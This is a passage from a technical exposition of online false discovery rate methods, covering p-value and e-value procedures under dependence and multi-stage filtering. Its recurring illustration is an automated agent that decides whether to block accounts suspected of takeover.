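$$P(p_i \le u \mid \text{earlier results}) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The table lists the assumptions roughly from strongest to weakest. The order is rough because positive dependence and conditional validity can each hold without the other.

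| Assumption about harmless cases | Procedure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other and of real cases | LORD++, SAFFRON | FDR and mFDR |
| Conditionally valid and positively dependent | LORD++, SAFFRON, alpha-investing | FDR and mFDR |
| Conditionally valid | LOND | FDR and mFDR |
| Conditionally valid | LORD++, SAFFRON, alpha-investing | mFDR |
| Independent of all tests more than $L$ places back | LORD++ or SAFFRON, ignoring the last $L$ results | mFDR |
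| Positively dependent | LOND | FDR |
| Any dependence | LOND with a logarithmic correction | FDR |
| Any dependence | Alpha-spending | FWER |

Even the last two rows require each p-value to be valid for the cases its stage receives, so correcting for dependence doesn't fix a verify stage calibrated on the wrong population.

Conditional validity is enough for the mFDR because that rate compares only expected counts, and the test levels still limit the expected number of false flags. The FDR divides false flags by all flags within each stream, so it also depends on which flags occur together. A single false flag is 100% of the flags in a stream if it is the only one, but 5% if there are 20. Under some kinds of dependence, false flags occur mostly in streams with few other flags, which raises the FDR even though the expected counts stay the same.

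LOND avoids this problem because it relies only on the flags already made, and later flags can only make a false flag's share smaller. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, prove that any rule based on conditionally valid p-values controls the FDR if it always satisfies

$$\sum_{j \le t} \frac{\alpha_j}{R(j-1)+1} \le \alpha.$$

Under such a rule, later tests use less of the error budget after a flag, but the flag never adds to the total budget, whereas in LORD++ it does. The two p-value versions, pL-RAI and pS-RAI, use a changing fraction of the remaining budget at each test, while LOND follows a fixed schedule.

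*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (Fisher, 2021) proves that LORD++, SAFFRON and alpha-investing keep their FDR guarantees when dependence tends to make extra flags accompany a false one. Roughly, a small p-value for a harmless case must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. The testing rule must also never flag fewer cases when some p-values get smaller. The proof also covers some forms of adaptive stopping, such as ending the tests after a set number of flags.

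Fisher still requires conditional validity, and shows that this condition is stricter than it appears. If a continuous p-value is conditionally valid, either it is independent of the information used to set its test level, or there is a strictly more powerful p-value that is. The refused proposal illustrates the second case. Its old p-value remains valid, but $(p-a)/(1-a)$ is also valid and always smaller. A case with $p = 2\%$ that failed at 1% could have entered the second test with a p-value of about 1%. When no more powerful p-value exists, conditional validity therefore requires setting the test level without any information related to the p-value.

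### Ignoring recent results

When dependence is local, so that each p-value may depend on the previous $L$ but not on older ones, the procedure can leave those $L$ results out when it sets the next level. Zrnic and colleagues call the excluded tests a conflict set, which can also contain unfinished tests. This approach extends their method for overlapping investigations. The procedure gives no reward for a flag until its test has left the conflict set.

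With the ten proposals and shares used earlier, a lag of two cuts LORD++'s blocks from five to three. At proposal 3, the level is 0.21% instead of 1.46%, because the flag at proposal 2 doesn't count yet. LORD++ no longer blocks the payroll clerk at proposal 6, but it could just as easily have missed a real takeover there.

The method also works when p-values within a batch depend on each other in any way, as long as different batches are independent and each test's level uses only results from earlier batches. An agent could treat all the logins from the Lisbon conference as one batch if it recognises their common cause. If the whole stream forms one batch, no flag can raise the level of a later test.

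A shared calibration set is harder to handle this way, because an unlucky set affects every p-value until the team replaces it, and the resulting dependence lasts longer than any short lag.

### When the form of dependence is unknown

Zrnic and colleagues prove that the slightly stricter version of LOND controls the FDR under positive dependence, however far back the dependence reaches, without requiring conditional validity. Comparisons with a shared group of normal accounts might satisfy the positive dependence condition. The condition is less plausible when evidence against one account counts in favour of another, for example when the agent is working out which of two employees let an intruder in.

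With no assumption about dependence, Javanmard and Montanari divide LOND's $i$-th share by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{i},$$

which is about 2.9 at the tenth test, 5.2 at the hundredth and 7.5 at the thousandth. The sum grows like a logarithm. On the ten proposals, this correction leaves LOND with a single block, the same one that alpha-spending makes.

The idea comes from a correction that Benjamini and Yekutieli proved for the offline Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With $N$ tests, that procedure can flag a p-value between $(k-1)\alpha/N$ and $k\alpha/N$ only if it flags at least $k$ in total, so a false flag in that interval adds at most $1/k$ to the false share. A harmless case's p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it lands in each interval with probability $\alpha/N$. Adding these contributions over all intervals and all $N$ cases gives an expected false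 share of at most $\alpha(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)$.

The procedure therefore has to run at about 0.67% to guarantee 5% over 1,000 tests. The full sum arises only if every false flag occurs with the fewest other flags that allow it. Real pipelines are unlikely to behave that way, but a guarantee that holds under any dependence has to cover that case.

### What happens when independence fails

Simulations suggest that LORD++ and LOND often stay within their limits without these corrections. Robertson and Wason generated test scores with correlations of 0.5, some positive and some negative, and set a 5% limit on the FDR. LORD++ and LOND stayed below that limit in every setting. SAFFRON stayed within it with 50 hypotheses, but reached about 8% with 1,000 hypotheses when roughly 5% of them were real effects.

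Their likely explanation is that when a common influence makes many harmless p-values small at once, SAFFRON counts them as real effects and sets its levels too high. SAFFRON exceeded the limit when the sizes of the real effects followed a normal distribution, but not when they were constant or exponentially distributed.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in streams of 500 tests where neighbouring tests were the most strongly correlated. SAFFRON far exceeded its 5% limit when correlations were strong and real cases were rare, while LORD++ stayed within the limit. The researchers warn that LORD++ has no guarantee under such complex dependence, so its good results may not carry over to other data.

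Zhang and colleagues also tested the procedures on counts of New York taxi passengers, recorded every half hour from July 2014 to January 2015. Five marked periods contained known disruptions: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a snowstorm. They removed the trend and the seasonal pattern, calculated p-values from what remained, and ran each procedure with a target of 20%.

| Procedure | Share of flags outside the marked periods |
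|---|---|
| pS-RAI | 19.5% |
| pL-RAI | 19.7% |
| SupLORD | 21.7% |
| LORD++ | 26.1% |
| SAFFRON | 36.1% |

SAFFRON also made more than twice as many discoveries as LORD++. The ranking agrees with the simulations, but these percentages come from a single stream with five marked events, so they are not false discovery rates. A procedure with an FDR of exactly 20% would be above 20% in some streams and below it in others. SupLORD, which has an FDR guarantee under conditional validity, also slightly exceeded the target here.

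A flag outside the marked periods may not be false, either, since a concert or an unlisted storm can change taxi traffic. Dependence may not be the only cause of the high figures. The researchers computed the p-values from a normal distribution fitted to residuals that they assumed were independent. If that distribution fitted badly, the p-values would have been invalid even without dependence.

### False alarms that arrive together

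Dependence can make errors cluster without changing their average rate, as with the single finding that triggered 200 blocks. Suppose the agent tests 1,000 harmless accounts a day at a level of 0.1%, which produces one wrong block a day on average. If the tests are independent, about 63% of days have at least one wrong block, and practically no day has more than 20. If a common influence instead gives every pair of normally distributed scores a correlation of 0.5, only about 14% of days have any wrong blocks, but those days average seven, and about one day in a hundred has more than 20.

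The FDR can stay low despite such bursts. In a simulation by Javanmard and Montanari with correlations of 0.5, the corrected Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the FDR below 5% while the mFDR reached 45%. A simple example gives nearly the same figures. Suppose the agent makes ten correct blocks every day and also makes 200 wrong ones on four days in a hundred. The false share is zero on 96 days and about 95% on the other four, so the FDR is 3.8%. But 800 of the 1,800 blocks over the hundred days are wrong, or 44%. In Javanmard and Montanari's simulation, the corrected version of LOND kept both rates below 5%.

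A low mFDR doesn't rule out bursts either, because it limits only averages. Robertson and Wason suggest limiting the false discovery exceedance instead, which is the probability that the share of false flags in a stream reaches some threshold. By Markov's inequality, an FDR of 5% limits the chance that at least half of a stream's flags are false to 10%, but that may still be far too high for an agent that locks accounts.

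Online procedures can also prolong a burst, because they give the same reward for false flags as for correct ones. After 20 wrong blocks during the Lisbon conference, LORD++ adds 20 rewards of 5%, spread over the levels of later tests, and the next logins may come from the same hotel. Ignoring recent results for long enough delays those rewards until the conference is over. It doesn't prevent the first wave of wrong blocks, which depends on levels already set.

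## Procedures that hold under any dependence, and their price

LOND needs a logarithmic correction to control the FDR under any dependence between its p-values, and that correction lowers its test levels. Procedures built on e-values don't need it, because they rely on a bound on each e-value's expectation, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations under any dependence. If ten harmless accounts each have an e-value with an expectation of at most 1, the total has an expectation of at most 10, even if all ten e-values come from the same misleading log.

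### e-BH and e-LOND

e-BH takes a fixed batch of $N$ e-values, finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of them are $N/(k\alpha)$ or more, and flags the $k$ largest. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2026) describes it as the e-value counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with an FDR of at most $\alpha$ under any dependence.

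An agent that must decide on each case as it arrives can use e-LOND, which Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, introduced. Its test levels are the same as LOND's, with shares $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ that sum to 1. It flags proposal $i$ if

$$e_i \ge \frac{1}{\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha\gamma_i\,(R(i-1)+1),$$

where $R(i-1)$ is the number of earlier flags. Suppose the account-blocking agent uses e-LOND as its final check, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and the same shares as before, $\gamma_i = 1/(i(i+1))$. The threshold for proposal $i$ is then $20\,i(i+1)$ divided by one more than the number of earlier blocks.

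| Proposal | e-value | Earlier blocks | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 40 | |
| 2 | 150 | 0 | 120 | Block |
| 3 | 90 | 1 | 120 | |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 200 | |
| 5 | 350 | 1 | 300 | Block |
| 6 | 250 | 2 | 280 | |

Without the block at proposal 2, proposal 5 would have faced a threshold of 600 and failed.

### Why the proof needs no independence

The FDR after $t$ proposals is a sum over the harmless ones:

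$$\text{FDR} = \sum_{i \text{ harmless}} E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{e_i \ge 1/\alpha_i\}}{\max(R(t),1)}\right] \le \sum_{i \text{ harmless}} E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{e_i \ge 1/\alpha_i\}}{R(i-1)+1}\right] \le \sum_{i \text{ harmless}} E\left[\frac{\alpha_i e_i}{R(i-1)+1}\right].$$

The first inequality holds because a flag on proposal $i$ brings the total to at least $R(i-1)+1$. The second holds because $\alpha_i e_i$ is at least 1 whenever the procedure flags the proposal, and is never negative. Since $\alpha_i$ contains the factor $R(i-1)+1$, that factor cancels, which leaves

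$$\alpha \sum_{i \text{ harmless}} \gamma_i\,E[e_i] \le \alpha.$$

A p-value version of this proof would require an extra assumption at the second inequality. The numerator there is $\mathbf{1}\{p_i \le \alpha_i\}$, and the level $\alpha_i$ depends on earlier flags, so replacing the numerator by $\alpha_i$ requires that $p_i$ still be valid given those flags. Independence would ensure this. The e-value inequality holds in every outcome, before any averaging, regardless of how $e_i$ and the earlier flags are related.

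Each e-value must still have an expectation of at most 1 over the harmless cases that reach its stage. Suppose the detect stage flags 5% of harmless alerts and the verify stage reuses the same e-value. The e-value's average among the flagged harmless alerts can be as high as $1/0.05 = 20$, so the verify stage has to divide it by 20.

When evidence arrives query by query, the e-value is the value of the e-process when the investigation stops. The highest value so far can't be used instead, because its expectation can exceed 1. The decision to stop must also depend only on that case's own evidence, unless the e-process remains valid given the other cases. If an agent can tell from a related case that the e-process is about to fall, and stops just before it does, its e-values will average above 1.

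### Turning an earlier "no" into a "yes"

At proposal 3, the e-value of 90 fell short of 120 because the agent had made only one block. Fischer and colleagues propose online e-BH, which reconsiders such refusals as Fisher's deadline method does for p-values, but without a deadline. After each new proposal, it looks for the largest $k$ such that at least $k$ of the proposals so far satisfy

$$e_i \ge \frac{1}{k\,\alpha\gamma_i},$$

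and flags those proposals. When proposal 5 arrives, three proposals pass with $k = 3$: proposal 2 (threshold 40), proposal 3 (80) and proposal 5 (200). The agent therefore blocks the third account as well as the fifth. At proposal 6, $k = 4$ gives a threshold of 210, which 250 exceeds. Online e-BH blocks four accounts, compared with two for e-LOND. It always flags at least what e-LOND flags. In simulations of 1,000 hypotheses, it gained most when the evidence for real cases was weak.

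A pipeline can use a late "yes" if it has postponed the action, for example by only limiting the third account's payments at first. Before blocking the account, it should check that the facts still hold, because the owner may have regained control by then.

If the proposal was to stop a bank transfer that left at noon, approving it in the afternoon is too late. Late approval can also do harm, because online e-BH counts the late flag in $k$ and lowers the thresholds for other proposals. The 5% limit then applies to a set of flags that includes actions nobody carried out, and the false share among those carried out may be higher. e-TOAD, the e-value version of Fisher's method, avoids this by making each refusal final at its deadline. If proposal 3 expires before proposal 5 arrives, e-TOAD blocks neither proposal 3 nor proposal 6, whose threshold is again 280.

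### When the agent decides when to stop

An ordinary online FDR guarantee applies at times fixed in advance, such as after the thousandth proposal. But an agent may end its run after its first block, or hand over to a person after its tenth. Suppose a day starts with harmless accounts and ends with a large attack. By midnight, the agent's correct blocks may far outnumber one early mistaken block. If the agent had stopped to report after its first block, it would have reported only the mistake.

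Fischer and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the SupFDR, which is the expected value of the highest false share the stream ever reaches. Whatever the stopping rule, the false share at stopping can't exceed this highest share. They prove that e-LOND, online e-BH, e-TOAD and LOND with the logarithmic correction all keep the SupFDR at or below $\alpha$ under any dependence. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the 10% limit on the chance that half the agent's blocks are wrong therefore holds over the whole run, not just at one fixed time.

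Uncorrected p-value procedures have a weaker guarantee. When the p-values of harmless cases are positively dependent, the proven SupFDR limit for LOND is

$$\alpha\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

or about 20% for a nominal 5%. Online BH, the p-value version of online e-BH, has the same limit, and for small $\alpha$ it can come arbitrarily close to it even with independent p-values. In the worst case, a long run of harmless proposals comes first and overwhelming real cases follow. Each real case loosens the thresholds for the harmless proposals still on hold, and the agent stops when the false share is high.

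### e-GAI and its extra condition

Zhang and colleagues designed e-GAI, the framework behind pL-RAI and pS-RAI, for e-values. Its e-value counterpart of pL-RAI, e-LORD, replaces e-LOND's fixed shares with a fraction $\omega_t$ of the remaining budget:

$$\alpha_t = \omega_t\left(\alpha - \sum_{j<t}\frac{\alpha_j}{R(j-1)+1}\right)(R(t-1)+1).$$

The fraction rises after a refusal and falls after a flag. This flexibility requires conditional validity. For every harmless proposal, e-GAI needs

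$$E[e_t \mid \text{decisions on proposals } 1, \ldots, t-1] \le 1,$$

whereas e-LOND needs only $E[e_t] \le 1$. In the proof, the fixed share $\gamma_t$ becomes a random quantity. If harmless e-values tend to be large just when the share is large, the expected product can exceed the expected share, and the bound fails. The condition covers only the earlier yes-or-no decisions, not all the data behind them, but it still rules out arbitrary dependence.

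Zhang and colleagues compared the procedures on correlated streams in which 40% of the hypotheses were real effects, with a 5% FDR limit. A related procedure, e-SAFFRON, deducts from the budget only for tests with e-values below 10, but deducts slightly more for each one. In the table, $T$ is the length of the stream.

| Procedure | Starting fraction | Missed, 500 tests | Missed, 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
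| e-LOND | | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| e-LORD | $1/T$ | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| e-LORD | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| e-SAFFRON | $1/T$ | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| e-SAFFRON | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 61.3% | 72.0% |

Most of e-LORD's advantage seems to come from knowing $T$ rather than from adapting to the results. With Zhang and colleagues' default settings, $\omega_t$ soon settles close to its starting value, and e-LORD then nearly matches e-LOND with shares that shrink by a factor of $1 - 1/T$ per test. For 500 tests and about 140 flags, that fixed schedule gives a final test level of $0.10\alpha$, which matches the reported average. A designer who knows $T$ could therefore use this schedule in e-LOND and probably get most of the benefit without the extra condition. An agent on an endless stream doesn't know $T$, and a starting fraction that is too large exhausts the budget early. With a starting fraction of $1/\sqrt{T}$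 and 500 tests, e-LORD's last flag came on average at test 275.

### Online e-closure and donations

*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives two ways to lower e-LOND's thresholds without adding assumptions about dependence.

Online e-closure considers every set $S$ of proposals that might be the harmless ones. For each set, it pools the evidence into one e-value $e_S$, in which the first member gets weight $\gamma_1$, the second $\gamma_2$, and so on. The agent may add a block only if, for every $S$,

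$$\text{false share if exactly the proposals in } S \text{ are harmless} \;\le\; \alpha\,e_S.$$

The true set of harmless proposals is one of the sets that the procedure checks. The actual false share is therefore at most $\alpha$ times an e-value, and its expectation is at most $\alpha$.

For proposal 3, this lowers the threshold from 120 to 51, so the agent can block the account without waiting for later evidence. Blocking it would bring the number of blocks to two. If one were wrong, the false share would be 50%, so the pooled e-value must be at least $0.5/0.05 = 10$. This requirement is hardest to meet for the set containing proposals 1 and 3, whose pooled e-value, $3/2 + e_3/6$, reaches 10 when $e_3 = 51$. Sets that include proposal 2 pass easily because its e-value is 150.

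Donations use a different kind of slack. The proof for e-LOND sets aside an expectation of 1 for every proposal, but this is needed only for the harmless ones. The procedure can therefore move up to 1 unit from each earlier e-value to the new one, weighted by the shares, as long as every earlier block still passes. At proposal 6, the available donations total 0.80. Dividing by $\gamma_6 = 1/42$ gives the new proposal 34 units, which lowers its threshold from 280 to 246.

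| Proposal | e-value | e-LOND threshold | With donations | With e-closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 120 (block) | 117 (block) | 111 (block) |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 112 | 51 (block) |
| 4 | 0.4 | 200 | 185 | 31 |
| 5 | 350 | 300 (block) | 277 (block) | 61 (block) |
| 6 | 250 | 280 | 246 (block) | 41 (block) |

E-closure does well here because half or more of the proposals have strong evidence, and these use up hardly any shares. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, its lead over donations also grew with the proportion of real cases. When nearly every proposal is harmless, the most demanding set contains almost all of them and the thresholds fall much less. E-closure is also slow: its run time reached about an hour as the stream grew to 3,000 hypotheses, while donations took milliseconds.

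Neither method always beats the other. On the New York taxi data, e-LOND raised 8 flags inside the marked periods, e-closure 10 and donations 16. The e-values came from fitted densities and had no formal guarantee, so the counts show only how the methods can differ on one stream.

Both methods allow a few false flags among many correct ones, because the FDR does. With 24 earlier blocks and donations totalling 0.80, the donation threshold would be zero, so the agent could lock an account with no evidence. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor, such as never blocking below an e-value of 20. The guarantee still holds because the agent can always decline a block that the procedure permits.

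### Converting a p-value to an e-value

A stage that produces only p-values can still join these procedures. It needs a calibrator, a function $f$ that never rises as $p$ rises and satisfies

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp \le 1.$$

Then $f(p)$ is an e-value. The obvious choice, $1/p$, fails because its integral is infinite. A simple valid choice is $f(p) = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$, but this conversion weakens the evidence considerably. A p-value of 1% becomes an e-value of only 5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.06%.

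If the designer knew the test level $a$ in advance, the conversion would cost nothing. The calibrator could equal $1/a$ for p-values up to $a$ and zero above it, and the e-value test would flag exactly the same cases. In LOND, however, the level depends on how many flags came before, so the calibrator has to divide its total of 1 among all the levels that might apply. Xu and colleagues give one that does this in steps:

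$$f_t(p) = \frac{1}{k\,\alpha\gamma_t} \quad \text{for } \frac{(k-1)\,\alpha\gamma_t}{\ell_t} < p \le \frac{k\,\alpha\gamma_t}{\ell_t}, \quad k = 1, \ldots, t,$$

and zero for larger p-values, where $\ell_t = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/t$. Running e-LOND on these e-values reproduces LOND with its logarithmic correction. The correction is thus the cost of not knowing which level a p-value will face.

In the earlier stream of ten p-values, proposal 5 had a p-value of 0.2%, which this calibrator converts to an e-value of 200. With one earlier block, the threshold is 300, so the agent does not block proposal 5, although ordinary LOND would have.

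A stage with a calibration set can also compute an e-value directly. If $s$ is a non-negative suspicion score for the new alert and $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the scores of $n$ harmless ones, then

$$e = \frac{(n+1)\,s}{s + s_1 + \dots + s_n}$$

has an expectation of 1 when the new alert is harmless and exchangeable with the others. Many alerts can share one calibration set, because e-LOND tolerates the resulting dependence. The set still has to be large. With 999 harmless alerts, the e-value can't exceed 1,000, but under the shares used here the seventh proposal needs 1,120 if the agent has blocked nobody before it.

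### The price in missed detections

The drawback of e-values is easiest to see with the earlier detector, whose scores are three standard deviations higher for real takeovers. Suppose 100 tests share a 5% budget equally and the agent has reached the last one without a block. Each test then has a level of 0.05%.

| Procedure | Dependence it allows | Takeovers missed |
|---|---|---|
| LOND with p-values | Positive dependence, or p-values valid given earlier decisions | 61% |
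| LOND with the logarithmic correction | Any | 77% |
| e-LOND with likelihood ratios | Any | 85% |
| e-LOND with boosted likelihood ratios | Any | 75% |

The third row is consistent with Xu and Ramdas's theorem that e-LOND always flags at least as much as corrected LOND, because the theorem assumes that the p-value is $1/e$. A detector with a known score distribution has a much smaller p-value. For a score of three standard deviations, the e-value is 90 and $1/e$ is 1.1%, but the exact p-value is 0.13%. Xu and Ramdas advise using e-LOND when e-values are available and corrected LOND when only p-values are. A designer who has both should compare the power of the two procedures first. e-LOND is the better choice for evidence gathered query by query, because the p-values for such evidence usually come from an e-process anyway.

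Boosting, in the last row, recovers some of the loss. The procedure uses only a few thresholds (here 2,000, 1,000, 667 and so on), so rounding an e-value down to the nearest one changes no decision. Rounding lowers the expectation, so the designer can multiply the e-value before rounding by a factor that brings the expectation back to 1. For this detector, Fischer and colleagues calculate a factor of 3.07 if the designer ignores evidence that would count only with more than ten flags, and about 1.17 otherwise. Boosting requires knowing how harmless scores are distributed.

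Xu and Ramdas also gain power by multiplying each threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. At proposal 3, with an e-value of 90 and a threshold of 120, the agent would block the account with probability 75%. The guarantee still holds, but an operator would struggle to explain to the account's owner that the block depended on a random draw.

Designers who know something about the dependence may do better with p-values. Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 hypotheses in which each test could depend on its neighbours up to $L$ places away, and compared e-LOND with a version of LORD that ignores the last $L$ results. With the stronger of their two signals, e-LOND caught more real cases than LORD only once $L$ reached 250. Every procedure missed real cases while keeping its FDR well below the 30% limit.

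## Why control at every stage need not control the final actions

Even a procedure that is valid under any dependence between tests limits the share of false flags only across the full set it produces. A later stage usually acts on some of those flags and drops the rest, and the share of false flags among those it keeps can be much higher.

Suppose the detect stage typically sends 100 findings to the act stage, 10 of them false, so its FDR is 10%. The act stage has time for only 15 findings and picks the most alarming. If 8 of those are false, 53% of the blocks are spurious, even though the detect stage has stayed within its limit.

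Such a result is quite plausible, because ranking cases by how alarming they look can favour innocent oddities. Intruders try to look ordinary, while a payroll clerk using a new laptop in a foreign hotel can look suspicious. If a later stage keeps a fraction $\kappa$ of the findings, the false share can grow by a factor of up to $1/\kappa$. For example, if 10 of 100 findings are false and the later stage keeps 15, including all ten false ones, the false share rises from 10% to 67%. A random choice would leave the share at 10% on average, and a good verifier would lower it.

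### Filtering and its repair

*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2020) studies this problem for any rule that selects a subset of discoveries. One common rule keeps only the most specific findings. The account-blocking agent might find that an outsider used an account, that the outsider controls the mailbox, and that the outsider is redirecting the owner's salary. The last finding is the most useful for choosing an action but the most likely to be false, because it can be true only if the others are. In a toy example from the paper, keeping the most specific findings raises the share of false findings from 1/6 to 1/3.

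Their repair, Focused BH, chooses the threshold with the filter already in mind. For $m$ hypotheses and a target $q$, it takes the largest p-value threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{m\,t}{\text{number of findings left after filtering those with } p \le t} \le q.$$

The numerator is an upper limit on the expected number of false findings before filtering. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same numerator but divides it by the number of findings before filtering.

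Suppose the 100 findings come from 1,000 alerts, of which 120 are real takeovers, and the detector is the earlier one, whose scores are three standard deviations higher for real cases. At a 10% target, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is about 1%, yielding roughly 90 true findings and 9 false ones. If only 15 will survive the filter, Focused BH lowers the threshold to $0.10 \times 15/1000 = 0.15\%$. About 1.3 harmless alerts then pass on average, so even if the act stage blocked all of them, only about 9% of its blocks would be wrong. The detect stage now catches 62 takeovers, or 51% instead of 75%, but that is still far more than the act stage can handle.

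A limit on the FWER still holds when the pipeline drops findings, because dropping findings can't create a false one. With a 10% limit, the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 alerts is 0.01%, and the detector still catches about 28 takeovers. A pipeline that can act on only 15 cases may therefore take just as many actions under this stricter guarantee, though it has fewer urgent cases to choose from.

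The designer must fix the filter in advance. Focused BH then controls the FDR for positively dependent p-values if the filter is monotonic, meaning that extra findings or smaller p-values never reduce the number it keeps. "Keep the 15 most severe" meets this condition if the p-values remain valid given whatever determines severity. If the p-values are independent, Focused BH also controls the FDR for some other filters. A version with a logarithmic correction covers any filter and any dependence, but Katsevich and colleagues warn that it may be very conservative and suggest limiting the FWER as a simpler choice.

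A language model that reads the findings and picks the urgent ones is hard to use as a filter. The team would have to freeze the model and its prompt, then rerun it at every candidate threshold, and it would be hard to check that the filter is monotonic. Trying several prompts and keeping the most interesting output also breaks the guarantee. If the team chooses among $L$ filters after seeing their outputs, each filter has to meet a target of $q/L$.

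In easier settings, the repair can sacrifice few findings. Katsevich and colleagues looked for links between one genetic variant and 3,265 diseases in British health records, keeping only the most specific findings. At a 5% target, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which doesn't account for this filtering, reported 28 diseases. Focused BH, which does, reported 24, and Holm's method, which controls the FWER, reported 13.

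### Why an average guarantee is not enough

Filtering also changes the cases that the next stage receives. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that rely on fallible predictions, analyses when guarantees for separate components combine into one for the whole system. These guarantees compare an algorithm's performance with the best possible in hindsight and don't concern false discoveries, but the same reasoning applies here.

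Their analysis of a chain requires the last component's bound to hold for every history that could lead to its input. For a verifier, this is conditional validity, which keeps the overall error rate within the limit whatever the earlier stages do. A marginal bound holds only on average over a test set, so it can fail when an earlier stage changes how common each kind of case is.

Suppose the verifier wrongly approves a block for 1% of harmless accounts whose owners are at home and 41% of those whose owners are travelling. If a tenth of owners are travelling, the verifier's average error rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 41\% = 5\%$. But if the detect stage flags only travellers, the verifier's error rate on the harmless accounts it receives is 41%. If the errors came from fresh randomness, like a coin toss unrelated to the account, the rate would stay at 5%. Zhao and colleagues therefore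 require either fresh randomness or a guarantee that holds for adaptively chosen inputs.

They also show that a bound for the whole system requires a limit on how much each stage can worsen the next stage's problem, which the stages' own guarantees don't provide. The system can be imperfect even if every component is perfect by its own measure. They offer these results as sufficient conditions for particular cases and list a fuller theory of composition as an open problem.

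A team can test the whole pipeline instead of relying on the theory. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends this when every stage has run on the same tasks. An exact binomial bound then assumes only that the tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, so it holds however the stages depend on each other. For example, if all 300 test runs succeed, the pipeline's reliability is at least 99% with 95% confidence.

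When a team has data only on single stages and pairs of stages, the paper computes the lowest reliability consistent with those data. It also considers fitting a model of the dependence between stages, but if the model is wrong in a way that cannot be detected from those data, the resulting bound can be wrong almost every time.

Four designs deal with the problem in different ways.

### Controlling error only at the final check

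A designer can treat the detect and investigate stages as generating proposals for the final check, in which case they need no error guarantee. The final check tests the null for the action itself, "the facts do not warrant blocking this account". Testing a different null, such as "this login is ordinary", would not be enough, because evidence against it may only show that somebody tried to guess a password and failed.

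In the earlier stream of 1,000 alerts, the detect stage passed on 49.5 false flags and 9 true ones. If the final check has equally strong but independent evidence and tests at the 1% level, it approves about 0.5 wrong blocks and 6.7 correct ones, so about 7% of the blocks it approves are wrong. If the detect stage deteriorates and passes on twice as many false flags, that share rises to 13%. An online procedure such as e-LOND can prevent this rise because it sets its test levels from the blocks it has approved.

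The design limits the share of executed actions that are false alarms if two conditions hold. The final evidence must be valid given whatever led the earlier stages to propose the case, and the pipeline must execute exactly the actions the check approved. If a later step drops some of them, the filtering problem returns. The check also can't recover takeovers that earlier stages missed, so a designer will want those stages to forward cases liberally.

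The assumption about evidence fails if the final check starts from the e-value used to select the account. For example, 20 harmless accounts might share a login server, with exactly one of them, chosen at random, showing a suspicious trace at any time. That account gets an e-value of 20 and the others get 0. Each e-value has an expectation of $20/20 = 1$, so all are valid. But if the agent selects the account with the largest e-value, the final check always starts at 20, and with a threshold of 20 the agent always blocks a harmless account.

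Li and Chen (2026) prove in *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* that choosing a hypothesis based on past evidence leaves later evidence valid but can raise the expected starting e-value from 1 to as much as $m$, the number of candidates, and that no smaller limit holds without more structure. The final check should therefore start again at 1 with new evidence or divide the old e-value by $m$.

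### Combining the stages' evidence for one action

Starting again at 1 discards the evidence from earlier stages. Instead, each stage can compute an e-value against the same null hypothesis, that the block is unwarranted, and the agent can act on the combined e-value. The right way to combine the e-values depends on how they are related.

If each e-value is valid given the earlier ones, the agent can multiply them. For two stages,

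$$E[e_1 e_2] = E\big[e_1\,E[e_2 \mid e_1]\big] \le E[e_1] \le 1.$$

If the e-values may depend on each other in any way, the agent should average them, possibly with weights fixed in advance. *E-values* proves that no other symmetric rule valid under such dependence gives a larger result than the unweighted average, except where the other rule's result is at most 1 and so useless as evidence.

Suppose the detect, investigate and verify stages produce e-values of 4, 12 and 6, and the agent's threshold for blocking is 20. The last column shows the result if the verify stage instead finds evidence of innocence and produces an e-value of 0.1.

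| Rule | When it is valid | Combined e-value | With 0.1 from the verify stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Any dependence | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Average of the three pairwise products | Independent e-values | 48 | 16.5 |
| Product of $(1+e)/2$ | Each valid given the earlier ones | 57 | 8.9 |
| Product | Each valid given the earlier ones | 288 | 4.8 |

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* notes that the product varies widely because one small e-value can cancel several large ones. It recommends rules like the third for evidence that arrives in sequence. These rules bet only part of the accumulated evidence at each step and can adapt the size of the bet to earlier results. In this agent, however, a designer may want a strong sign of innocence to cancel all the evidence before it.

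*Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that the opposite is true of p-values, which are simple to combine when they are independent and hard to combine when they are arbitrarily dependent.

Multiplying dependent e-values can give a badly wrong result. The clerk's one mailbox rule was counted three times, as three e-values of 4, which multiplied to 64. If 10% of ordinary accounts have such a rule, the agent blocks all of them, when its threshold should allow it to block at most 5% of ordinary accounts. Averaging the three e-values gives 4, which is too low to block any of these accounts.

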